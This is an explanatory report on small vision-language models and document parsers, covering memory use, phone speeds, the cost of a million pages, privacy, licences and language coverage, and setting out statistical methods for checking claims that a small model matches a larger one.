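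How much quantisation reduces a model's accuracy depends on how carefully it is done. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 — 6-bit (MLX)*, a Hugging Face page for a user's conversion of the model to run on Apple computers, reports that a 4-bit version tends to get stuck in loops on difficult scripts. The 6-bit version, at about 0.9 GB, avoids this. In *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) had more success quantising a 4-billion-parameter document parser from the company LlamaIndex. They stored many layers at 4 bits, kept the sensitive ones at 8 or 16, and found no measurable loss on their benchmarks.

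Image tokens need memory too. For each token, every layer of the language model stores vectors called keys and values, which it reuses to generate later tokens. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 36 layers, each storing eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers at 2 bytes per number, one token needs 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 0.15 MB. A page image of 2,500 tokens adds 0.37 GB. A video of 384 frames, the most that Molmo2 accepts, would add 4.6 GB at 81 tokens per frame, which is more than the model's parameters need at 4 bits each.

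The vision encoder also needs working memory. *HyperVL* (2025), from Xiaomi, describes standard encoders as a critical bottleneck on phones because they are slow and use a lot of memory when processing large images. Xiaomi's model limits peak memory by cutting each image into tiles.

Processing many pages at once on a server takes far more memory than transcribing one page at a time. Cui and colleagues measured an average of 42 GB for a version of PaddleOCR-VL on a single data-centre card, although its parameters take up only about 2 GB. Much of the 42 GB is space for parallel requests.

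### Speed on phones and single graphics cards

Most published phone measurements come from the companies that make the models. Cactus Compute's *Mirage* (2026), which is unrelated to Asadi and colleagues' paper of the same name, describes the smallest of these models. AiSeek reports the measurements Tether made of its own VisionPsy2 models. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge* describes the largest model, which a user tested independently in Hugging Face's *A 3B Vision Model Running at 13 Tokens/Second — on a Phone*.

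| Model | Parameters | Phone | Memory | Speed | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | 51 million | Galaxy S26 | 22 MB for the model | 0.07 seconds per image | Cactus Compute |
| VisionPsy2-490M | 490 million | Galaxy S26+ | 0.8 GB | 2.9 seconds per answer | Tether |
| VisionPsy2-850M | 850 million | Galaxy S26+ | 1.2 GB | Under 4 seconds per answer | Tether |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 3.1 billion | Galaxy S26 Ultra | About 3 GB | 20 tokens per second | Liquid AI |
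| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 3.1 billion | Galaxy S26 | Not stated | 13 tokens per second | A user |

These speeds suit short answers better than long transcripts. The Liquid AI model would take 70 seconds to transcribe a 1,400-token page at the company's reported speed and 107 seconds at the user's. The two speeds come from different phones, so the user's lower speed doesn't show that Liquid AI exaggerated.

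Users also have to wait for the model to process the image before the first word appears. Tether made a faster version of its earlier model that uses only 64 tokens for a 512-by-512-pixel image. According to Tether AI Research's *VisionPsy-Nano-460M-Flash-GGUFs*, the faster version starts answering 10 to 25 times sooner than two models of similar size and keeps about 98% of the full version's quality. Its ability to read small print probably drops more than that average suggests.

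Document parsers handle one or more pages per second on a single data-centre card. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.5* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.43 pages per second for its model on an Nvidia A100. The *GLM-OCR Technical Report* (2026) gives 1.86 pages per second for GLM-OCR and 1.22 for PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, with requests sent one at a time. Rangapur and colleagues report about 10 pages per second for OCRia-1 on the much newer B200, with 64 requests at once. Each team measured its own model under different conditions, so these figures don't establish which parser is fastest.

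### The cost of a million pages

The following example compares a small parser on a rented card with several paid services. It makes these assumptions:

- Each page needs 1,400 output tokens, the average implied by the PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 speed test.
- Models billed by the token also receive 1,200 input tokens per page. About 1,120 of these are for the image, which is what Google charges for an image with one of its Gemini 3.1 models.
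- The closed models don't reason before answering. Google bills reasoning as output, so it would raise the cost.
- The parser runs on an Nvidia H100 at the speed measured on the older A100, which probably overstates its cost.
- Every page succeeds the first time, and staff time is free.

At 1.43 pages per second, a million pages take 194 hours. IntuitionLabs lists H100 rental at $2.69 and $3.29 an hour, and the example uses the higher price. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens from December 2026. The example applies Google's 50% discount for batch work that can wait. The price of OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna comes from Maxim AI. Mistral AI gives the price of its closed parser, OCR 4, and the Allen Institute for AI gives the price of its open parser, olmOCR 2, which outside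 companies also sell as a service.

| Option | Price | One million pages |
|---|---|---|
| olmOCR 2 (7 billion), run by an outside host | $0.10 input, $0.20 output per million tokens | $400 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 (0.9 billion), rented H100 | $3.29 an hour | $640 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 input, $0.50 output per million tokens | $820 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, batch | $0.125 input, $0.75 output per million tokens | $1,200 |
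| Mistral OCR 4, batch | $2 per 1,000 pages | $2,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, batch | $2 input, $10 output per million tokens | $16,400 |

The rented parser costs about one twenty-fifth as much as Gemini 4 Carbon, but only a fifth less than GPT-6 Luna. Self-hosting therefore looks much more attractive when compared with a provider's most expensive model than with its cheapest. The table doesn't compare quality, and the cheap closed models may transcribe worse than either the parser or Gemini 4 Carbon.

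Other estimates put self-hosting in the same range. Spheron, which rents out graphics cards, estimates $50 to $100 for 100,000 pages, or $500 to $1,000 per million. In *The OLMOCR Project*, Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini (2026) list $165 for their own olmOCR, $315 for PaddleOCR-VL and $6,112 for GPT-4.1. Their caption gives these as prices for 10,000 pages, but they fit a million, since the same list has Mistral's service at $1,000 and Mistral AI's *OCR* (2025) gives its price as $1 per 1,000 pages. Open models aren't always cheap, as the list has the open parser Chandra at $4,000.

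Suppose an engineer spends 40 hours installing and testing the parser at $100 an hour, or $4,000 in total. The parser saves about $15,800 per million pages compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, so it would recover that cost after about 250,000 pages. Compared with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it saves only $560 per million pages and would need about 7 million pages to recover the cost. Compared with GPT-6 Luna, it would need about 22 million.

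**Idle time.** A service that must respond at any hour needs a card running all month, which costs about $2,400 regardless of how many pages arrive. The batch discount no longer applies to the closed models, so Gemini 4 Carbon costs 3.3 cents per page and Flash-Lite 0.24 cents. Renting the card is cheaper than Carbon above about 73,000 pages a month, but cheaper than Flash-Lite only above about a million.

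If a person takes a minute to fix each mistake, at $30 an hour, each correction costs 50 cents. One extra mistake every 32 pages would then cancel the parser's price advantage over Gemini 4 Carbon, and one every 900 pages would cancel its advantage over Flash-Lite. If people correct the results, accuracy on a company's own documents therefore matters much more than the price of computing. This could favour a large model for photographed pages, where many small parsers do worse, and a small parser for clean ones.

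### Privacy, continuity and the work they require

For medical records, the need to keep images on site can be reason enough to choose an open model, even if a closed model is cheaper and more accurate. Running the open model on a rented GPU gives weaker protection, because the images still go to the rental company's data centre. Using it through an outside host gives up most of the privacy benefit.

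Closed services vary in how they treat customers' data. Google uses content from the free tier of its Gemini service to improve its products, but not content from the paid tier. Organisations can also install some closed models, such as Mistral's OCR 4, on their own computers, so an organisation that only needs to keep its documents in-house doesn't necessarily need an open model.

Open-weight models are more dependable over the long term, because the provider of a closed model can withdraw it, change it or raise its price. Mistral's standard price for transcription rose from $1 per 1,000 pages for its May 2025 model to $4 for OCR 4. Gemini 4 Carbon's price doubled on 1 December 2026, when a promotion ended.

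However, a fixed model does not improve. Baidu released PaddleOCR-VL in October 2025, version 1.5 in January 2026 and version 1.6 in June. A user who wanted the latest version would have had to test and install two replacements in eight months. The provider of a closed service runs and repairs the servers, although customers should still retest after each change.

Users are also responsible for security. The sample code in PaddlePaddle's *PaddleOCR-VL*, Baidu's page for the first version, turns on a setting that lets the software run code from the model's online repository. If someone tampered with that repository, their code could run on the user's computer. Users can reduce the risk by reviewing one version of the code, using only that version and isolating the program from other systems.

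Getting a model to work reliably can take as much effort as training it. When Poznanski and colleagues switched olmOCR's output format from JSON to YAML, the share of pages it had to retry fell from about 40% to 1%. Such engineering fixes accounted for much of a 10-point rise in its benchmark score.

Fine-tuning for a new language can be harder still. In *Optimized fine tuning config for RTX 4070 ti super*, Hugging Face user milad13731995 described trying to adapt PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 to Bengali on a consumer graphics card. The user said the model was "hallucinating a lot" and asked whether there was an official tutorial. One case doesn't show how common such failures are, but the freedom to adapt a model is of little use to someone without the skills or training data.

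### Licences and what developers disclose

Two models with the same licence give users the same permissions, but their developers may disclose very different amounts about them, and that disclosure determines what users can check or rebuild.

| Release | Licence | Commercial use | Training data | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Not released | For running and fine-tuning |
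| olmOCR 2 | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Released | For running and training |
| MedGemma | Google's own terms | Yes, with conditions on clinical use | Not released as a set | For running and fine-tuning |
| Molmo2 | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Released | For running and training |

Apache 2.0 is a software licence that lets people use, change and sell a work if they keep its legal notices. It has no list of forbidden uses, whereas Google's terms for MedGemma restrict some uses. A hospital must also follow the rules for medical devices, whatever the licence allows.

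Outsiders can search olmOCR's data for test pages or check which kinds of document it includes, but they cannot do this for PaddleOCR-VL-1.6. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how Baidu's developers found the previous version's weak points and then searched internal collections for similar pages. Another team could copy the method but not the data. olmOCR is not fully open either, because it started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose training data is not public.

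A published report on a model doesn't guarantee that people can use the model. When Rangapur and colleagues described OCRia-1 in October 2026, they were still only planning to make a version of it available.

Closed providers' terms can also restrict how developers train open models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their services' output to build competing models, which limits distillation. Developers have still trained many small models partly on closed models' output. GPT-4.1 transcribed olmOCR's main training pages, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced olmOCR's synthetic pages. Rangapur and colleagues used proprietary models, which they don't name, to transcribe the real pages for OCRia-1.

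It is unclear whether a document parser competes with a general-purpose assistant, and a provider may give a developer special permission. The provider's terms bind its customers, so someone who only downloads the finished parser has not normally agreed to them. A company that wants to repeat the training with the same closed model would have to agree to them, even if the parser has an Apache licence.

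### Languages and help for blind people

Small models differ widely in the languages they cover. Baidu lists 109 for PaddleOCR-VL, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai, while Mistral lists 170 for its closed OCR 4. Poznanski and colleagues kept only English documents when they trained olmOCR. Cactus Compute's Mirage can read only the Latin alphabet. In the company's own demonstration, it puts the wrong accent on the French word "ARRÊT" on a stop sign.

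A long list of supported languages doesn't show how well a model reads each one. Rangapur and colleagues tested parsers on 721 difficult French pages, where Mistral OCR 4.1 scored 54.1 and the 4-billion-parameter LightOnOCR-3 scored 71.4. OmniDocBench's pages are mainly in Chinese and English, so a high score on it is little evidence of how well a model reads Bengali or Amharic. Someone choosing a parser for those languages would need to test it on their own pages.

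Models that run on phones could help blind people read letters, labels and screens without sending private images to a company or needing an internet connection. But the phone tests by Liquid AI, Tether and Cactus Compute measured speed and memory, not whether blind people found the answers useful. Invented details are a particular danger because a person who cannot see the image may not easily notice when the model gets a medicine label or a price wrong. Trials with blind users would need to count such errors separately from omissions and check whether the model flags photographs that are too blurred to read.

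## How to check a claim that a small model matches a larger one

The quickest way to check a claim that a small model matches a larger one is to work out whether the gap between their scores is larger than chance would produce. This requires only the scores and the number of test items. Checking for contamination, selective reporting and unequal treatment of the models requires more information, and developers often publish only part of it.

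### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. On a different but equally good sample, the same model would score a little higher or lower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of this variation. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* independent right-or-wrong items correct, it is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

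A score of 80% on a benchmark of 1,555 items, roughly the size of ScreenSpot-Pro, has a standard error of one percentage point. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 78% to 82%.

The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If one model scores 80.1% and another 80.9% on those 1,555 items, the gap has a standard error of 1.4 points, and its interval runs from −2.0 to +3.6. This result doesn't show which model is better, nor does it show that they are equal, since a true gap of three points would also fit it. A claim of parity needs an interval narrow enough to rule out any gap that would matter to a user.

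On ScreenSpot-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro's 6.1-point lead over BiGrounder-4B is well beyond sampling error, but BiGrounder-4B's 2.7-point lead over GroundGUI-8B is not.

The formula is valid only if the items are independent, but many tests include several questions about one image or, like PureDocBench, show one page in several conditions. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For scores that give partial credit, such as TEDS, the standard error is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √*n*.

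### Comparing two models item by item

Two models usually find many of the same items hard. Comparing their answers to each item removes much of the variation that comes from the mix of easy and hard questions. If *d* is the difference between the two models' scores on an item, the standard error of the average difference is:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{n}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

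The version on the right is for right-or-wrong items, where *b* counts the items that only one model got right and *c* those that only the other did. Suppose a small and a large model each answer the same 200 questions:

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 146 | 4 |
| Small model wrong | 14 | 36 |

The small model scores 75% and the large one 80%. The standard error of this 5-point gap is 4.2 points when calculated from the two scores alone, so the gap could easily be due to chance. A paired calculation, which compares the two models on each test item, gives a standard error of 2.1 points. The 95% confidence interval is then about 0.9 to 9.1 points, which is some evidence that the large model is better.

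Even when two models are compared item by item, a small lead may be due to chance. A gap of 0.8 points on 1,555 items is 12 items, which would be hard to attribute to chance only if there were no more than about 36 items that one model got right and the other got wrong.

Readers often can't do this calculation because developers don't publish the individual answers. As a rough substitute, readers can use one model's own standard error, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found was usually about the same as the paired standard error across many pairs of language models. By that rule, showing that two models scoring about 80% are within one point of each other would take about 6,400 items. A specialist and a general-purpose model may fail on different items, so comparing them could take more.

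A model can also answer the same question differently on different runs, and averaging several runs reduces this source of error. In Wang's example of a programming test with 164 problems, for a gap between two models to be distinguishable from random variation, it has to reach 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. *evalci* (2026) describes a free program that calculates such intervals from a table of individual results.

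### Looking for contamination

*Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) describes two ways a VLM can be exposed to a test question during training. Its language model may have read the question as plain text before it learned to use images, or its visual training may have included both the question and its image.

The most direct check is to search the training data for benchmark examples. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) did this for an open training set by converting each image into a vector and flagging those with a similarity of at least 0.95 to an image from any of 66 benchmarks. The released dataset still includes the flagged images because a match doesn't prove contamination. The same photograph may be paired with a different question in the training data. Matching text alone is also unreliable, since "What is the title of this chart?" appears with thousands of unrelated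 charts. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) therefore removes an example only when both the image and the text match.

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that about 3% of the test images in two benchmarks also appear in LAION, a large collection of web images. If memorisation raised a model's accuracy on those images from 80% to 100%, its overall score would rise by 0.6 points. An increase of that size could explain many claims of a new best score, but not a ten-point lead.

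A search can't find what the language model memorised in earlier training on text, and outsiders can't search data that a developer keeps secret. A search can also miss test images that are closely related to training images but aren't copies. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found tissue slides from the same hospitals in both training and test data, even where removing slides from the same patients seemed to have worked.

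Another method needs no training data. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, altered test images so that a different answer became correct. For a question about a speed limit, they generated a similar street scene with a different number on the sign. A model that can read the sign should still answer correctly, while one that memorised the original answer should often fail. To test the method, they deliberately trained models on the test items:

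| Qwen2-VL-7B | Original MMStar items | Altered items |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the test | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| One pass through the test | 89.9% | 60.4% |
| Three passes | 99.0% | 56.0% |

Withholding the images was a less reliable test for contamination. After three passes of training on MMStar, one version of LLaVA scored 13 points higher with the images, but its score without them fell from 19.4% to 8.7%. A low score without images therefore doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated.

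Testing with altered images gave a less clear result when the leak was more realistic. Park and colleagues mixed another benchmark, RealWorldQA, into 665,000 ordinary training examples and trained LLaVA on them once. The model scored 51.8% on the original items and 50.0% on the altered ones. They count any drop as a sign of contamination, but this one was eight items out of 440, which could be chance. The leak also hadn't raised the original score, so missing it would have done little harm.

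The method also works only if the answer depends on the image. Even then, Park and colleagues discarded about two thirds of the MMStar items because the altered versions had no clear answer. In 2% to 3% of the images they kept, the scene had changed so much that a contaminated model might escape detection because it no longer recognised the image.

Testers can instead write new items after the model's training has ended. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates this for a general visual benchmark. Its system collects images uploaded within the past year, writes questions about them and checks the answers with software tools. An update costs about $30, and the first produced 5,900 items. Human checkers found 96% of the answers correct. The remaining 4% matter when models' scores are only a point or two apart. A recently uploaded picture may also be an old one, or may predate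 a newer model's training.

New items can also test something slightly different from the old ones. Six models ranked fairly similarly on the old and new versions overall (a rank correlation of 0.83), but much less so on individual tasks (0.43). On broad questions about a scene, the 2023 model LLaVA-1.5 beat Qwen3-VL-8B by 11 points, which looks more like a problem with answer formats or labels than a real difference in vision.

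Even uncontaminated items may not test the intended skill. For items with several images, the image-free baseline is not enough, because one image may be sufficient to answer the question. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,688 such items from 19 benchmarks and found that 24.2% could be answered from one image or the question alone.

### Choosing the best result after the fact

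A team that tries many things and reports only the best results will overstate its model's ability, even if every score is accurate. Suppose a small model and its rival are equally good, and the team compares them on 20 independent benchmarks. The small model will lead on about ten by luck, and there is a 40% chance (1 − 0.975²⁰) that at least one of its leads will pass the usual test for statistical significance. If a paper listed only those ten benchmarks, the small model would appear to win on all of them.

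The same thing happens with checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different points in training, and with prompts and settings. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, model the scores of *k* versions of one model as correlated, because similar versions tend to fail on the same items. If all the versions are equally good, their model implies that the best one will score above its true ability by an average of:

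$$SE \times m_k \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the versions' scores, and *m*ₖ is the average of the largest of *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.00 for 27. With a standard error of one point, the expected excess is:

| Correlation between versions | Best of 10 | Best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 points | 2.0 points |
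| 0.46 | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.92 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |

Yang and Chen measured both of the higher correlations in one family of fine-tuned models, using different assumptions about how the test questions were sampled. At a correlation of 0.46, picking the best of ten equally good versions by test score would by itself produce a lead larger than the gap between 80.1% and 80.9%. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a version on a separate validation set and testing only that one.

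Large companies also report results selectively. Yang and Chen cite evidence that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public ranking platform before one release and published the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that such practices tend to favour large proprietary developers, so selective reporting can make a small open model look worse as well as better.

Selection can inflate a leaderboard's top score even when every team submits only one model, because the first-place model is more likely than the others to have been lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing random sets of test items and ranking the models again. Across 14 benchmarks, the top scores were too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the estimate was 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 increases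 in the record during 2025 were smaller than that.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, suggests three checks for averages over several benchmarks. They are whether the gap is large compared with its variation between tasks, whether the leader wins on most tasks, and whether removing a few tasks would reverse the order. On ten public leaderboards, more than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one of these checks. Oh regards an order as fragile if removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer reverses it. VisionPsy2-850M's lead over Qwen3.5-2B is fragile by this standard because it depends on one benchmark out of 26.

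### What a fair comparison requires

The rival should be current. A win over GPT-4o at finding buttons says little about the closed models available two years later.

Both models should receive the same original image files, but the right resolution depends on the purpose of the comparison. A buyer needs results at the best resolution each model supports, while a researcher comparing designs may prefer to give each model the same number of image tokens. Shrinking every image to one size can hurt one model more than the other. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), accuracy declined more gradually for a model with a fixed input size than for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose token count depends on the size of the image.

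The comparison should also account for tools and reasoning. If a small model can crop the screenshot and produce up to 29 outputs before it clicks, the larger model should be allowed to do the same, or the results should show how many outputs each used. Settings with the same name may differ between models, as Roboflow's low effort setting does.

Developers know their own model's best settings. *Youtu-VL* (2026), for example, describes image resolutions and prompts that the developers chose separately for each benchmark. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it favours that model unless the rivals' settings are chosen the same way.

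Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, measured how much prompt choice and significance testing can change the result of a comparison. They compared two early medical VLMs with the general-purpose models they came from, on eight sets of questions. When they chose the prompt to suit the medical model and compared raw scores, the medical models won 10 of the 16 comparisons. When they chose a prompt for each model separately and counted only statistically significant differences, the medical models won one, lost three and tied twelve.

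Very small models can be especially sensitive to the answer format. In an example from *RAMP* (2026), SmolVLM-256M correctly answered "No" when asked whether a photograph contained a couch, but gave "yes" a probability of 88% when it had to choose between options A and B. The larger models in *Promptception* (2025), including GPT-4o, also changed some answers when only the wording of the prompt changed.

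The scoring program can matter as much as the prompt. Cho and colleagues scored the same answers from 21 models with their own program and with the official programs of eight benchmarks. Accuracy on a benchmark changed by up to 17.5 points, and as many as 25 of the 210 pairs of models changed order. *RankShift* found similar reversals among document parsers. Testers should also count missing answers and answers the program couldn't read, since exhausted quotas and unfamiliar coordinate formats can be mistaken for poor vision.

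### Tuned specialists and untuned rivals

Researchers disagree about whether it is fair to compare a specialist model trained for a task with a general-purpose model that wasn't. The practical argument for it is that a company that wants to transcribe invoices will choose between models as they are, and the specialist's training is part of what the company would be getting. The company may not have the examples or skills to tune the larger model, and if that model is closed, the company can't download it to tune. If the specialist makes fewer mistakes on the company's own invoices, it doesn't matter to the company whether the larger model could have been trained to do better.

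A small model may match a larger one because it is more familiar with the test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared text models on mathematics problems and found that fine-tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter model led the original by an average of 27 points. They then briefly trained every model with reinforcement learning, first on one example with its answer and then on the test questions without answers, where they rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often. The average gap almost disappeared. Models distilled from a stronger one kept an advantage, so some specialised training adds more than familiarity. Many small VLMs also learned from larger models, so part of their lead might survive a similar test.

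The result of tuning both models depends on the training examples and settings, and testers can't tune a model whose weights are secret. But where tuning both is possible, it can change the conclusion. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both the medical and the general-purpose VLMs on three sets of medical questions, the medical models won one of six comparisons, lost one and tied four.

A comparison with an untuned larger model can show that a small model does the job better as released, provided the testers gave the larger model clear instructions about the format and, where possible, a few worked examples. Showing that a small model can do what a large one can requires comparing it with a larger model tuned on the same data. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) tests both situations, comparing ready-made specialists with lightly adapted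 general-purpose models and also comparing the two when both are adapted.

A results table should at least separate models trained for the test from models that weren't. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) does this for a test of labelling every pixel in street scenes, where a model trained for the test scores 84.2 and the best model without such training scores 69.9. Readers can then see that the second model outscored only other models that hadn't trained for the test.

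### What to disclose with a new best score

Two groups have proposed standard forms for reporting results. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, suggest a short summary for each model, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that has processed 101,843 published results and found systematic gaps in what they disclose. For a claim that a small VLM matches a larger one, the report should give:

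- the exact version and date of every model, with the size of any separate layout detector or planner
- the version of the benchmark, the number of items, and a confidence interval for the gap between the models
- the prompts, image sizes, tools, reasoning settings and number of attempts for each model, and which scores the team copied from elsewhere
- the scoring code and every model's individual answers, including those that were empty or unreadable
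- the score without images, if the test consists of questions
- whether the model trained on the benchmark's own examples or on similar ones, how the team searched for overlaps, and which training data it couldn't search
- how many checkpoints, settings and benchmarks the team tried, how it chose among them, and the results it left out
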